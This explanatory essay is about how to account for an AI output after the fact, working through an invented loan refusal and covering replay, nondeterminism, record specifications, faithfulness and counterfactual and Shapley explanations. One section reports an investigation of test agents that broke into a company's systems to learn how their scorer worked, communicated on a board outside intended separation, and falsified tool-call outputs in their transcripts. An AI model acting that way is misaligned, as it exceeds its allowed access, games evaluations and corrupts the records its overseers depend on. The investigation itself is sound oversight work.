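# Explaining an AI output after the fact: what counts as an adequate account of how it arose

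## What it means to ask how an output arose

Explaining an AI output after the fact means giving an account, weeks or years later, of how a system produced a particular output. An output is anything the system produces, such as a text, a score, a recommendation or an action. Computer scientists call this research field explainable AI. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) trace it back to the earliest days of AI research, particularly to expert systems, programs that gave advice by applying rules taken from specialists.

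The people who ask for such accounts want different things from them. *TED* (2018), a paper on teaching AI systems to explain their decisions, lists four groups: professionals who act on a system's recommendations (loan officers, physicians, judges), the people affected by those decisions, regulators, and the engineers who build the system. It concludes that nobody can write a meaningful explanation without knowing who will read it.

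### A loan refusal

This example and its figures are invented. A woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank uses an agent, a system in which a language model takes several steps, such as retrieving documents and calling tools. The agent fetches her credit file, which shows a steady income, three missed card payments and eleven months in her present job. The language model writes a one-paragraph assessment of the file, followed by a score of 54 out of 100. The main concern stated in the assessment is her short time in the job. The bank's ordinary software then applies a fixed rule that rejects every application scoring below 60, and the bank sends her a letter the same afternoon.

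Eighteen months later, the applicant writes to ask how the refusal came about. The bank has a loan officer who half remembers the case, a screenshot of the assessment in an old email, and a log entry that records her application as the input and the refusal as the output.

Meanwhile the system itself has changed. tianpan.co's *Reproducing an AI Decision Eighteen Months Later*, a blog post about a similar case, describes a hypothetical bank whose model provider has withdrawn the model, whose staff have edited the hidden instructions nine times and rebuilt the document index, and whose engineers never logged the settings. This is only one practitioner's illustration, but providers do withdraw models. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Using the Messages API* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 as retired on Anthropic's own platforms, and all requests to a retired model fail.

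### How a language model produces text

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which were fixed during training. Software feeds it a text, and the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The software picks one token by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, called sampling, then adds it to the text and runs the model on the longer text. It repeats this until the answer is complete.

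The model's earlier words become part of its input. In the loan case, the model wrote the paragraph before the score of 54, so every word of the paragraph, including the remark about her job, fed into the computation of that score.

The draw matters too. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through one step with a vocabulary of three words. After "The dog chased", the model gives raw scores of 2.0 to "cat", 1.0 to "ball" and 0.1 to "car". The software raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which yields probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. About one run in three will therefore continue with something other than "cat". A setting called temperature changes the odds: the software divides each raw score by the temperature before the exponential step. At a temperature of 0.5, "cat" rises to about 0.86, and at 2 it falls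 to about 0.50. (The paper prints 0.90 and 0.46, but its own formula gives these values.)

Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) conclude in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* that the same input will not necessarily produce the same output. The applicant's 54 might have been a 61 on another draw, even if nothing about her or her file had changed.

Two further facts affect what anyone can find out later. Most deployed models work from a system prompt, a block of instructions that sets the model's task and tone. Jurafsky and Martin describe it as "silently prepended" to whatever the user types. They also point out that a prompt leaves the weights unchanged. Processing the loan application therefore left no record in the model, and the only record would be whatever the bank stored at the time.

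### Why memory and screenshots fail

When people recall a past event, they reconstruct it from what they still remember and what they have learned since. The loan officer has handled a great many files in eighteen months and now knows that the applicant is unhappy. Even a perfect memory would cover only what appeared on the screen. The officer never saw the system prompt or the probabilities, and may never have opened the credit file.

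The bank could also ask the model, which did write the assessment, but the question wrongly assumes that the model retains a record of writing it. By default Anthropic's interface is stateless, so a developer has to send the whole conversation with each request, and the earlier replies in it "don't have to come from Claude". The bank could therefore paste in an assessment that the model never wrote and ask for the reasoning behind it. *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, a post on the blog AI Weirdness, describes a similar test. The blogger accused ChatGPT of having told her to plant her radishes too late. ChatGPT had given no such advice, but it apologised and said it had used generic frost timing better suited to tomatoes or beans.

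A forum essay, *AI chatbots don't know why they did it*, argues that this happens because a model answering a question about an earlier output runs a new computation on the text, and the way the network passes information through its layers would make it extremely difficult to replay the old computation inside the new one. The essay compares this to a person rereading something they wrote an hour ago and trying to recover the thought behind each letter. This argument is based on architecture, and how well models can report on their own processing has to be tested by experiment. In the loan case, if the provider has retired the model, the bank would also be asking a different model to explain the output.

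The screenshot at least dates from the right afternoon, and it shows the text on the display. It does not show which model version ran, what the system prompt was, which documents the agent retrieved or what the temperature was. It can also miss text that the model generated. In one example in Anthropic's documentation, the visible answer is the single letter C, but the bill is for 32 tokens because the model also produced "thinking" text, which the interface leaves blank unless the developer requests a summary. Anyone with a web browser can also change the words on a page before taking the screenshot.

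The missing documents are a particular problem with agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, finds that if a system did not record where each item came from and how it was used as it ran, auditors have to guess which retrieved record caused an action. The bank might be unable to show that the agent fetched this applicant's file and not that of someone with the same name.

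It could write a careful memo now. But Brandes (2026) objects in *Record Sufficiency*, a study of what records of decisions must contain, that a reader cannot tell a record written later from a rationalisation, even though the record may well be accurate.

### Four questions in one

The applicant's letter contains one question, and the bank could take it in four ways.

Someone who asks "What happened?" wants the sequence of events. A trace, the part of the stored record that lists the system's steps in order, provides it. Suppose the bank has a complete trace showing the agent fetching a file at 10:14, the model receiving it, the assessment, the 54 and the refusal. The applicant can follow every step and still not know whether her job or her missed payments led to the refusal.

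*Would it happen again?* To find out, the bank needs a replay, which means running the same system again from the record to see whether it produces the same output. Suppose the bank does this 100 times and 80 runs score below 60. The refusal was then likely but not certain. But all 100 runs used the same file, so the bank cannot use them to separate the effect of the payments from that of the job. The 20 approvals don't cast doubt on the trace either, because the score on the day was still 54.

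To find out what made the difference, the bank has to change something. When it deletes the missed payments from the applicant's file, most runs pass. When it leaves them in and gives her ten years in the job, the scores hardly change. This suggests that the missed payments made a difference, but they weren't the only thing that mattered, since a cut-off of 50 would also have got her the loan. The answer for one applicant can also differ from the answer for the model as a whole. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, gives the example of a credit model that generally puts half its weight on income, although credit history decides the outcome in one case.

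Whether a decision was right is a separate question from how it arose. Suppose the three missed payments belong to someone else with the applicant's name, and the credit bureau mixed up the files. Everything the bank has established so far would still hold, but the refusal would be wrong. Conversely, the bank's lending policy might require a refusal on her real file, even if the system reached its refusal badly. Brandes therefore separates the merits of a decision from the quality of its record, and notes that a good record of a wrong decision lets a reviewer find the error.

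People who argue about explanation are often answering different questions on this list. Sheh and Monteath similarly argue that much of the dispute over whether anyone can explain neural networks at all arises because the two sides expect different types of explanation.

### Faithful and plausible

An account is faithful if it matches the process that produced the output. It is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. The assessment's remark about eleven months in the job is plausible, since lenders do care how long an applicant has held a job, but the bank's tests suggest that it is not faithful.

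Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, show that an explanation can help users without describing how the model produced its output. They imagine a system that highlights the words supposedly behind each output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon do better at their task, because the sensible-looking highlights go with the correct answers. This system would score well on a test of whether explanations help people, though its highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached any of its outputs.

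Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. The danger is greatest for post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the output. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, presumably worse than no explanation, because the judge would rely on it.

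Sheh and Monteath compare explaining a decision to fitting a curve. Infinitely many functions pass through a single data point, and infinitely many explanations fit a single decision, though only one matches the process behind it. When a service robot does something surprising, they think an explanation that its owner can accept may serve better than the true one. For forensic and compliance work they want the true one, but they warn that the user may be unable to tell whether an explanation is the true one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, reports that even researchers can measure faithfulness only through indirect proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

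### Explanation and justification

An explanation is an account of how an output arose. A justification, according to Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), explains why a decision is good, without necessarily aiming to describe how it was made. For example, "Our policy excludes applicants with three missed payments" could be a sound justification for refusing an applicant even if the model's score depended on something else entirely.

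Builders of expert systems had already encountered this distinction. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, describes William Swartout's 1983 program XPLAIN as one of the first to make it. The review also warns that justifications can deceive. For example, telling users that the country's best physicians contributed to a system may persuade them to adopt it without telling them anything about its limits.

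Scholars disagree about how explanation relates to justification. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats explanation as one part of justification. An explanation gives the main factors behind a decision, and a justification adds why the decision was right and just. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that a justification by itself settles only whether the decision was a good one, not how the powerful reached it or whether they had the authority to make it. Górski wants consumers to have justifications above all. He points out that nobody asks a judge for the pattern of neurons that fired during deliberation, and that a table of model weights is about as little use to someone whom a bank has turned down.

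He is right about the table of weights, but the loan case shows what a justification can miss if the bank writes it afterwards. If the bank's letter cites the missed payments, the applicant can reply that they are not hers. If it cites her eleven months in the job, which is true and sounds reasonable, she will spend her effort contesting a point that hardly affected the score, and the mixed-up file will remain uncorrected.

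### Who asks for what

There are seven main views of what an adequate account must show. Engineers and auditors tend to ask for a record complete enough to replay. For example, *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) would have a bank log every event in the history of its advice chatbot, from the choice of base model to the latest configuration change. Data scientists more often look for the factors that made a difference to the output, while interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, want an account of the computation itself. Developers who supervise agents often begin with the reasoning text the model wrote before answering. Regulators and consumer lawyers ask for reasons an applicant can understand and contest, and courts ask for grounds they can check. Some statisticians and philosophers would rather rely on a model simple enough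 to read, or on proven reliability, than on an explanation.

The groups overlap, and many people hold one view about credit and another about medicine. The groups disagree most about whether anyone can tell a true account from a false one, and about whether the bank owes this applicant more because a machine, rather than the loan officer, scored her.

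## A complete record that can be replayed

Engineers and auditors who ask for a complete record want to check the loan refusal without having to trust the bank. They want to know which system ran, on what data and under which rules, and whether it gives the same result when someone else runs it. On this view, the bank has accounted for the refusal once an outsider can establish all of that.

The best-known legal version is "Accountable Algorithms" (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues. It asks for procedural regularity, which in the loan case means that the bank fixed its rules before it saw the applicant and applied the same rules to her as to everyone else. The bank can prove that it fixed the rules beforehand by using a cryptographic commitment. It takes the file that contains its rules, adds a long random number so that nobody can guess the contents, and computes a short fingerprint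 of both. Changing one character of the file would change the fingerprint. The bank publishes the fingerprint in January. If the applicant complains in June, the bank gives the file and the random number to an auditor, who computes the fingerprint again and compares it with the published one. The auditor can then confirm that the bank hasn't swapped the rules since January, while the rules stay secret from the public.

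Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka made a similar proposal for robotics in "The Case for an Ethical Black Box" (2017). They argued that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, so that accident investigators can work out what happened.

The great practical advantage of a record is that people can use it without understanding the neural network. Suppose the three missed payments do belong to another woman with the applicant's name. An auditor could find the error by opening the credit file that the agent fetched and seeing that the date of birth isn't the applicant's. An auditor could also use the record to catch a bank that raised its cut-off overnight or gave one branch harsher instructions.

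A commitment by itself proves only that a file hasn't changed. The bank could commit to one set of instructions and run another. Replay partly solves this problem. If the auditor runs the committed model on the committed instructions and documents and gets the exact paragraph in the old screenshot, the bank is unlikely to have invented any of the committed files.

### The loan record, field by field

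The bank's existing log entry lists only the application as the input, but the agent's software sent the model the application together with the bank's instructions and the credit file. The bank therefore needs to store the full text that reached the model. Without it, nobody can tell whether the software cut off the end of a long file or put the applicant's income in the wrong place.

The system prompt needs its own entry with a version number. Suppose one line told the model to treat less than a year in a job as a serious concern, and the bank's staff deleted that line a month later. Without the old version, nobody can tell whether the remark about her eleven months came from the bank's instruction or from the model.

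The bank has to store the text of each document the agent retrieved, so that it can establish what the model was given. It also has to store the version of the index, the searchable catalogue from which the agent picked those documents, to establish what else the agent could have found. If the agent worked from an outdated lending policy, the bank can see the mistake in the stored text, but it needs the old index to tell whether the current policy was missing from the catalogue or only ranked lower in the search.

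The model's name isn't enough to identify the model. Providers can serve the same weights at lower numerical precision to save money, or update the weights without changing the name. If a replay gives 61 where the original gave 54, the bank can't clearly interpret the difference unless it can show that it ran the same model.

The sampling settings are the temperature and the source of the random draws. If the bank lost the record of the temperature, it could not tell whether a score of 54 was typical or rare for this file.

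Tool calls are the requests the agent sent to other software. The record should hold the exact text of each request and reply. In the case of the mixed-up file, the request would show whether the agent gave the credit bureau a customer number or only a name, and so whether the bank or the bureau made the mistake.

The rule version covers the cut-off of 60, which is the easiest part to replay because ordinary software applying a fixed rule gives the same answer every time. For decisions of this kind, Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, proposes storing a "decision artifact" that holds the version of every policy applied, the circumstances at the time, and the options the system rejected, with the reasons. In a test on published sets of access policies, this record was enough to answer all six of Chernov's audit questions, while an ordinary log of approvals and refusals was enough to answer two.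 Chernov wrote both the questions and the format, so the score mostly illustrates that a usual log leaves out the alternatives. An applicant might well want to know, for example, whether the bank considered offering her a smaller loan.

Banks have more reason to overstate human review than any other part of the record. A ticked box marked "reviewed" doesn't show whether the loan officer saw the credit file or only the score, how long the review took, or whether the officer had the power to overrule the refusal. Without those details, nobody can tell whether a person or the system made the decision.

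### Why a replay fails by default

Suppose the bank has stored everything above and also sets the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. The same input should then produce the same text.

Running a language model again on the same prompt usually doesn't reproduce the same text, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test of this. They gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 continued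 with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

The cause begins with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> gives 10<sup>20</sup>, because 0.1 is too small to register, and subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> then gives 0. If 10<sup>20</sup> is subtracted from itself before 0.1 is added, the result is 0.1. He took eight numbers that should sum to zero, added them in random orders, and got 102 different totals.

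When replaying a request produces a different output, engineers commonly blame the many processor cores on a graphics chip, which work at the same time and finish in an unpredictable order. Horace He rejects this explanation because the operations that language models use to produce text don't depend on which core finishes first. Given exactly the same set of requests, the server always computes the same numbers.

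But a server saves time by processing many users' requests together in a batch, and the mix of requests keeps changing. The size of the batch affects how the software divides each long sum among the cores, and therefore the order of the additions. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one ranks first, and every later token builds on that choice. In the loan case, the wording of the assessment, and perhaps the score, could depend on how busy the provider's server was at the time. The bank has no way to record that load, and the applicant could not guess it.

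To fix this, He proposes batch invariance, which means rewriting the small programs that carry out each operation so that they add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With the rewritten programs, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. On one graphics chip running a much smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after the team improved one component. Going by the better figure, a bank would need about 60% more computing time, although Thinking Machines had put little effort into optimisation and a production system might do better.

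The remedy also has to be in place when the model produces the output. A bank that rents its model over the internet can't install it and can only ask the provider to. The remedy also doesn't carry over from one type of chip or software version to another. To replay an output eighteen months later, the bank would need the old weights, software and type of chip.

If the bank can't replay an application exactly, it can rerun the unchanged application many times to measure how much the score varies. If the score varies by up to three points, a two-point shift after the bank alters the file doesn't show that the alteration had any effect, because the score can move that much without one.

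### What the bank would have to store

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) turns these conditions into a specification for agents that make regulated decisions. The paper is a single-author preprint, nobody has tested the specification on a live system, and the costs given are reasoned estimates. The specification is still useful because it states a purpose for every requirement, and an auditor who has only the record can check whether the bank has met each one.

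The specification has four levels. At L0, a company keeps general documentation and whatever logs it chooses. At L1, an outsider can put the steps of one decision in order. At L2, an outsider can change one step and rerun the rest with the original random draws. L3 adds what a record needs to withstand hostile scrutiny. Mahale thinks most commercial monitoring tools already reach L1, and that the important jump is from L1 to L2, because L2 is the first level at which anyone can work out which step caused the result.

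| Level | Requirement | What the bank must keep | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | R1 | One identifier for the whole run, a number for each step, and a pointer to the step it drew on | Tidier logs only |
| L1 | R2 | The type of each step: model call, tool call, retrieval, memory access or branch | Tidier logs only |
| L1 | R3 | The inputs and outputs of every step, or fingerprints of them with the contents still retrievable | Grows with the number of decisions |
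| L1 | R4 | The rule that turns the score into a decision, with its version | Tidier logs only |
| L2 | R5 | The key from which each random draw came | Free at the design stage, impossible later |
| L2 | R6 | The probabilities the model computed at each draw | The most expensive item |
| L2 | R7 | Model version, numerical precision, software, chip, and whether the server was batch-invariant | Tidier logs only |
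| L2 | R8 | For each tool, whether it is safe to run again | Tidier logs only |
| L2 | R9 | Any outside data that a tool read, and when | Grows with the number of decisions |
| L3 | R10 | The run's record, for as long as the system's documentation | A matter of policy |
| L3 | R11 | A named party responsible for the whole run, or a shared key linking each party's part | A matter of policy, and needs every party |
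| L3 | R12 | The direction of each measured effect, and how often a derived figure had no valid value | Tidier logs only |

R4 forbids a language model inside the final rule because its randomness would mix with the effect the auditor is trying to measure. The bank's cut-off of 60 meets this requirement. R8 is needed because a replay does harm if it sends the applicant a second refusal letter or reports a second refusal to the credit bureau. Mahale wants the replay to skip such steps and log that it skipped them. R6 is demanding because a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at every draw. A bank that drops R6 can still find causes, but with wider margins of error.

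The source of randomness, R5, is easy to record and easy to overlook. In the three-word example from the previous section, "The dog chased" continues with "cat" at a probability of 0.659, "ball" at 0.242 and "car" at 0.099. To choose, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1. Anything below 0.659 gives "cat", anything from there to 0.901 gives "ball", and the rest gives "car". If the model wrote "ball", an auditor can work out from the text alone that the number lay between 0.659 and 0.901, but not what it was.

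That is enough to reproduce the original sentence, but not to work out what would have happened on a different input. Suppose a change to the prompt moves the probabilities to 0.72, 0.20 and 0.08. If the original number was 0.70, the altered run gives "cat". If it was 0.80, the altered run still gives "ball". Both numbers are consistent with the original text, so nobody can recover the answer unless the number or its source was stored.

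Corresponding random draws must also use the same numbers in the original and altered runs. An ordinary random generator produces numbers in sequence, so one extra draw early in the altered run changes the number every later draw receives. The auditor is then comparing two runs that differ in their random numbers as well as in the file. Mahale therefore requires that each number depend only on the run's identifier, the step and the repetition count. Without this, a step that had no influence can look exactly like the decisive one.

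### A record of the bank's decision

A bank could meet all twelve requirements and still not give the applicant the document she needs. Mahale's specification covers the steps a machine takes, while Brandes asks what an institution must write down when it gives something a status, such as "refused". For Brandes, the record must be true, and a reader who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the status, see its limits, work through the decision again and challenge it.

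Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses. For the loan, the bank would have to write down:

- what someone claimed about the application, and who claimed it
- why the matter wasn't already settled
- what material the bank considered
- who or what decided
- which rule applied, and how
- what status resulted, and for how long
- what the status does not establish
- what has to stay true for it to hold
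- whether anyone can work through the decision again, and which parts nobody can repeat
- where, and on what grounds, the applicant can challenge it

Several of these have no counterpart among the twelve technical requirements. For example, a refusal under one bank's policy doesn't establish that the applicant is a bad risk in general, but another lender might take it that way unless the record rules that out. And although L3 is meant to provide a contestable record, none of its requirements includes an address the applicant could write to.

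Brandes is the more lenient of the two on replay. The bank may state that nobody can repeat the decision, provided it explains why. That seems sensible where the decision involved a loan officer's judgement, which nobody can rerun, but less sensible where the only obstacle is that the bank chose not to store the random draws.

Under both proposals, a false record can pass every automatic check. Brandes demonstrates this with an invented record about a disputed label in a dataset. In the true version, one of three annotators disagreed, and so did a model. The false version removes the disagreement but still passes, because the checks can only compare parts of the record with each other. A reader would need a separate record, such as the annotation platform's own log, to detect the change. Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues, in which some described coworkers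 falsifying records.

Honest records can also be useless. In Brandes's sample of 25 published statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content, none addressed whether anyone could work through the decision again. One had only the word "VIDE", French for "empty", in the compulsory field for the facts. The sample is small, and a language model did the first round of grading, but platforms can clearly fill in a compulsory field without giving the required information.

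A replay is better at exposing some falsified records. If the bank swapped the credit file in its records but kept the real assessment, running the model on the false file would probably produce a different assessment. But if it also ran the model again on the false file and stored the new assessment as the original, the replay would match. Only a fingerprint lodged with someone else on the day of the assessment, or a copy the applicant kept, would then expose the swap.

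### Reconstructing an incident without a replay

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) investigates what the agents did and why. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent six days at OpenAI with a colleague from the AI safety group Redwood Research.

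The investigators couldn't replay anything because about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. They had to rely on stored material, which included more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board the agents had set up among themselves, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and its unedited reasoning text.

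The investigators spent much of their effort finding out how complete this material was. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they held little information about agents that used the board but stayed out of the attack. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a second, overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen because the agents had used the board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. From this they estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

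A log of commands alone would not have shown whether the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test or learn how it was marked. The fuller record supports METR's conclusion that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the software that marked the test. The attack grew out of a larger project on the board to fool the scorer, and the agents' reasoning text refers to the scorer repeatedly. Many agents were also already very confident that their tasks had no solution, so stolen solutions would have been of little use to them.

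The careful wording was necessary because some agents had tampered with the record. The investigators found tool calls with falsified contents in at least 96 transcripts. In one, an agent appears to run a command that prints "REAL", but the output reads "SPOOFTEST". All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler forgeries, which would be hard to spot in the same transcripts.

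Most transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the team had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. They made mistakes that the team missed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR says it can't rule out that they misled the team on purpose. Results also depended on how the team posed the question. With strict criteria, the team found that at least 20% of the agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with transcripts. With looser criteria, the figure was about 50%.

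METR does not know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The news site The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to cover this too, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Even a complete transcript from July could not settle that, because the training happened before the agents started.

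This is still a strong case for keeping records. Three outsiders established a great deal about some 1,200 agents in under a week on site, without running the main model. But they depended heavily on OpenAI, which chose the first batch of data, agreed to supply more and had the right to redact anything non-public. METR reports that the text notes any redaction that removed something important to its conclusions. A loan applicant with a complaint can't expect such cooperation, or the roughly $400,000 in computing credits that the analysis used.

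### The same output again

Critics of this view object that a perfect replay only produces the output a second time. Even with batch-invariant software and the original random draws, the auditor would get the same paragraph and the same 54, and the applicant still wouldn't know whether her job or the missed payments led to that result. The replay repeats the computation the auditor wanted to understand but doesn't explain it.

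The usual reply is that every other kind of account needs the record first. The bank can't test the effect of the missed payments without the original file and the original model. Researchers who study the computation inside a network need the exact weights and the exact input. The model's reasoning text is available later only if somebody kept it. A court that wants to know the bank's grounds for acting needs evidence from the time it acted.

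The reply is mostly right but slightly overstated. A bank that defends its system by its overall error rate doesn't need this applicant's record, and a bank that defends the refusal by pointing to its lending policy needs only her true financial details. More importantly, the original view was that a replayable record is an adequate account, while the reply establishes only that most other accounts require one. That leaves open what the bank should do with the record next.

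A complete record is enough to resolve some complaints. If it shows that the agent fetched the wrong woman's file, that explains the error, and a theory of how the model weighed her job would be a distraction. If the agent used the right file and applied the announced rules, the record rules out the simple errors but doesn't answer the applicant's question about her job and her payments.

The bank has to decide what to record before the first application arrives, because the random draws, the old index and the provider's server settings will be gone by the time someone complains. It therefore has to pay for storage, and perhaps run slower software, for every application, though nobody will question most of them. It also has to hold applicants' detailed financial data for years, which is a privacy risk. A bank might reasonably keep less for small loans than for mortgages.

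## What would have changed the output

A loan applicant who asks whether she was refused because of her job or her missed payments wants to know what the refusal depended on. Many data scientists treat every question about an output as a question of this kind. In their view, the bank has explained the refusal once it can say which changes to her file would have altered the result and which would not.

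### Why this rather than that

Philosophers of science developed the view for causes in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* states it roughly as follows: if C causes E, then changing C in the right way is a way of changing E. The phrase "in the right way" is needed because a barometer falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring on a storm. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward calls the right kind of change an intervention, which changes one factor and can affect the result only through that factor. For Woodward, an explanation shows how the result would have differed under such interventions.

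The bank intervenes in this sense when it deletes the missed payments from a copy of the file and changes nothing else. It would learn much less by comparing past applicants who had missed payments with those who hadn't. The two groups might also differ in income, and the bank couldn't separate the effect of the missed payments from that of income.

A why-question also implies a contrast that it doesn't state, as Bas van Fraassen pointed out in *The Scientific Image* (1980). "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean three things that need different answers: why Adam ate it rather than someone else, why he ate an apple rather than some other fruit, or why he ate it rather than leaving it alone.

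Peter Lipton's "Contrastive Explanation" (1990) argues that such an answer must cite something in the history of the actual event that has no counterpart in the history of the alternative. Lipton's example is paresis, a late complication of syphilis that only a minority of patients develop. Jones's syphilis explains why Jones rather than Smith has paresis, provided that Smith never had syphilis.

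In the loan case, the three missed payments may explain why the bank refused the applicant rather than approving her, but not why it refused her and approved a neighbour who had also missed three payments. To explain the different decisions, the bank would have to find a difference between the two files or admit that only the random draws differed.

Some philosophers think that facts of this kind are not enough for a full explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives the example of a clinical trial, which can show that a drug cures people without showing how it works. Philosophers who study mechanisms want the steps in between. Similarly, the bank's altered files don't show what happened inside the model. But according to the notes to the same entry, Woodward's approach counts many true claims about single events as explanatory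 because they answer questions about what would have happened otherwise. An applicant who learns that the missed payments made the difference can dispute them without knowing anything about neural networks.

### The smallest change that flips the result

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the output to be different. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender telling an applicant that it refused his loan because his income was £30,000, and that it would have offered the loan if his income had been £45,000. The lender can give this explanation without disclosing how its model works, or even understanding it. Wachter and colleagues wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or work out what to change before they apply again.

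Plenty of changes would turn the refusal into an approval, including an income of ten million pounds. Wachter and colleagues therefore look for the smallest change that does it, which they call the "closest possible world", a phrase from philosophy. A program can search for it. Let x be the applicant's data, x′ an altered copy, f(x′) the model's score for the copy, and y′ the score the applicant needed. The program looks for the x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

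λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The part in brackets measures how far the altered score is from the target, and d measures how much the program has changed the data. The program raises the number λ step by step, giving more weight to the distance from the target, until the altered score is close enough. The model stays fixed throughout.

Choosing d is difficult because nobody can say in the abstract whether an extra £5,000 a year is a bigger change than two more years at the same address. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each factor by that factor's typical spread among applicants, then adding up the results. Suppose half of all applicants have incomes within £10,000 of the median, and half have address histories within four years of the median. Then £5,000 and two years both count as 0.5. Adding up the changes also tends to favour an altered copy in which only one or two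 factors differ, which is easier to explain in a letter.

Their experiment with law students shows how much the result depends on how distance is measured. A small neural network predicted first-year grades from each student's earlier grade average, entrance-exam score and race. The researchers then searched for the nearest change that would have produced an average prediction. For one student, with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the network predicted below-average results. When the researchers measured distance in raw units, the nearest change was a grade average of 8.4, far above what any student can get, and an exam score of 20.6. When they adjusted for how widely each factor varies, it was a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1. The student would therefore be advised to improve their grades under the first measure and their exam score under the second.

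Changing a number in a file also differs from changing it in real life, where other inputs may change with it. A man who moves to another city for a job that pays £45,000 has a new address, so his next score may be lower than the letter led him to expect. This is a good objection to treating the letter as advice, but it matters much less for explaining how a past output arose, because the model received only the numbers.

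### Dividing the score among the factors

A second approach, feature attribution, gives each input factor a share of the output. The popular program SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses a method that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture. Each partner's share is the average change in the total when that partner joins, taken over every order in which the partners could join.

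The arithmetic is easier to follow with an invented lender that is simpler than the bank in the main example. This lender computes an approval score between 0 and 1, with no random draws, and lends to anyone who scores at least 0.50.

| Missed payment | Short address history | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.70 | Approved |
| Yes | No | 0.50 | Approved |
| No | Yes | 0.60 | Approved |
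| Yes | Yes | 0.20 | Refused |

The refused applicant has both a missed payment and a short history. Adding the missed payment first lowers the score from 0.70, the score of someone with neither problem, to 0.50, a change of −0.20. Adding it after the short history lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.20, a change of −0.40. The missed payment's share is the average of these two changes, −0.30. The same calculation for the short history gives −0.10 and −0.30, so its share is −0.20. The shares add up to −0.50, the whole gap between 0.70 and 0.20.

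For any number of factors n, the share of factor i is:

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S runs through every group of factors that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of factors in the group. v(S) is the score when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the others have those of whoever she is compared with. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two factors, this fraction is always one half. Twenty factors form more than a million groups, so programs usually estimate the shares from a sample.

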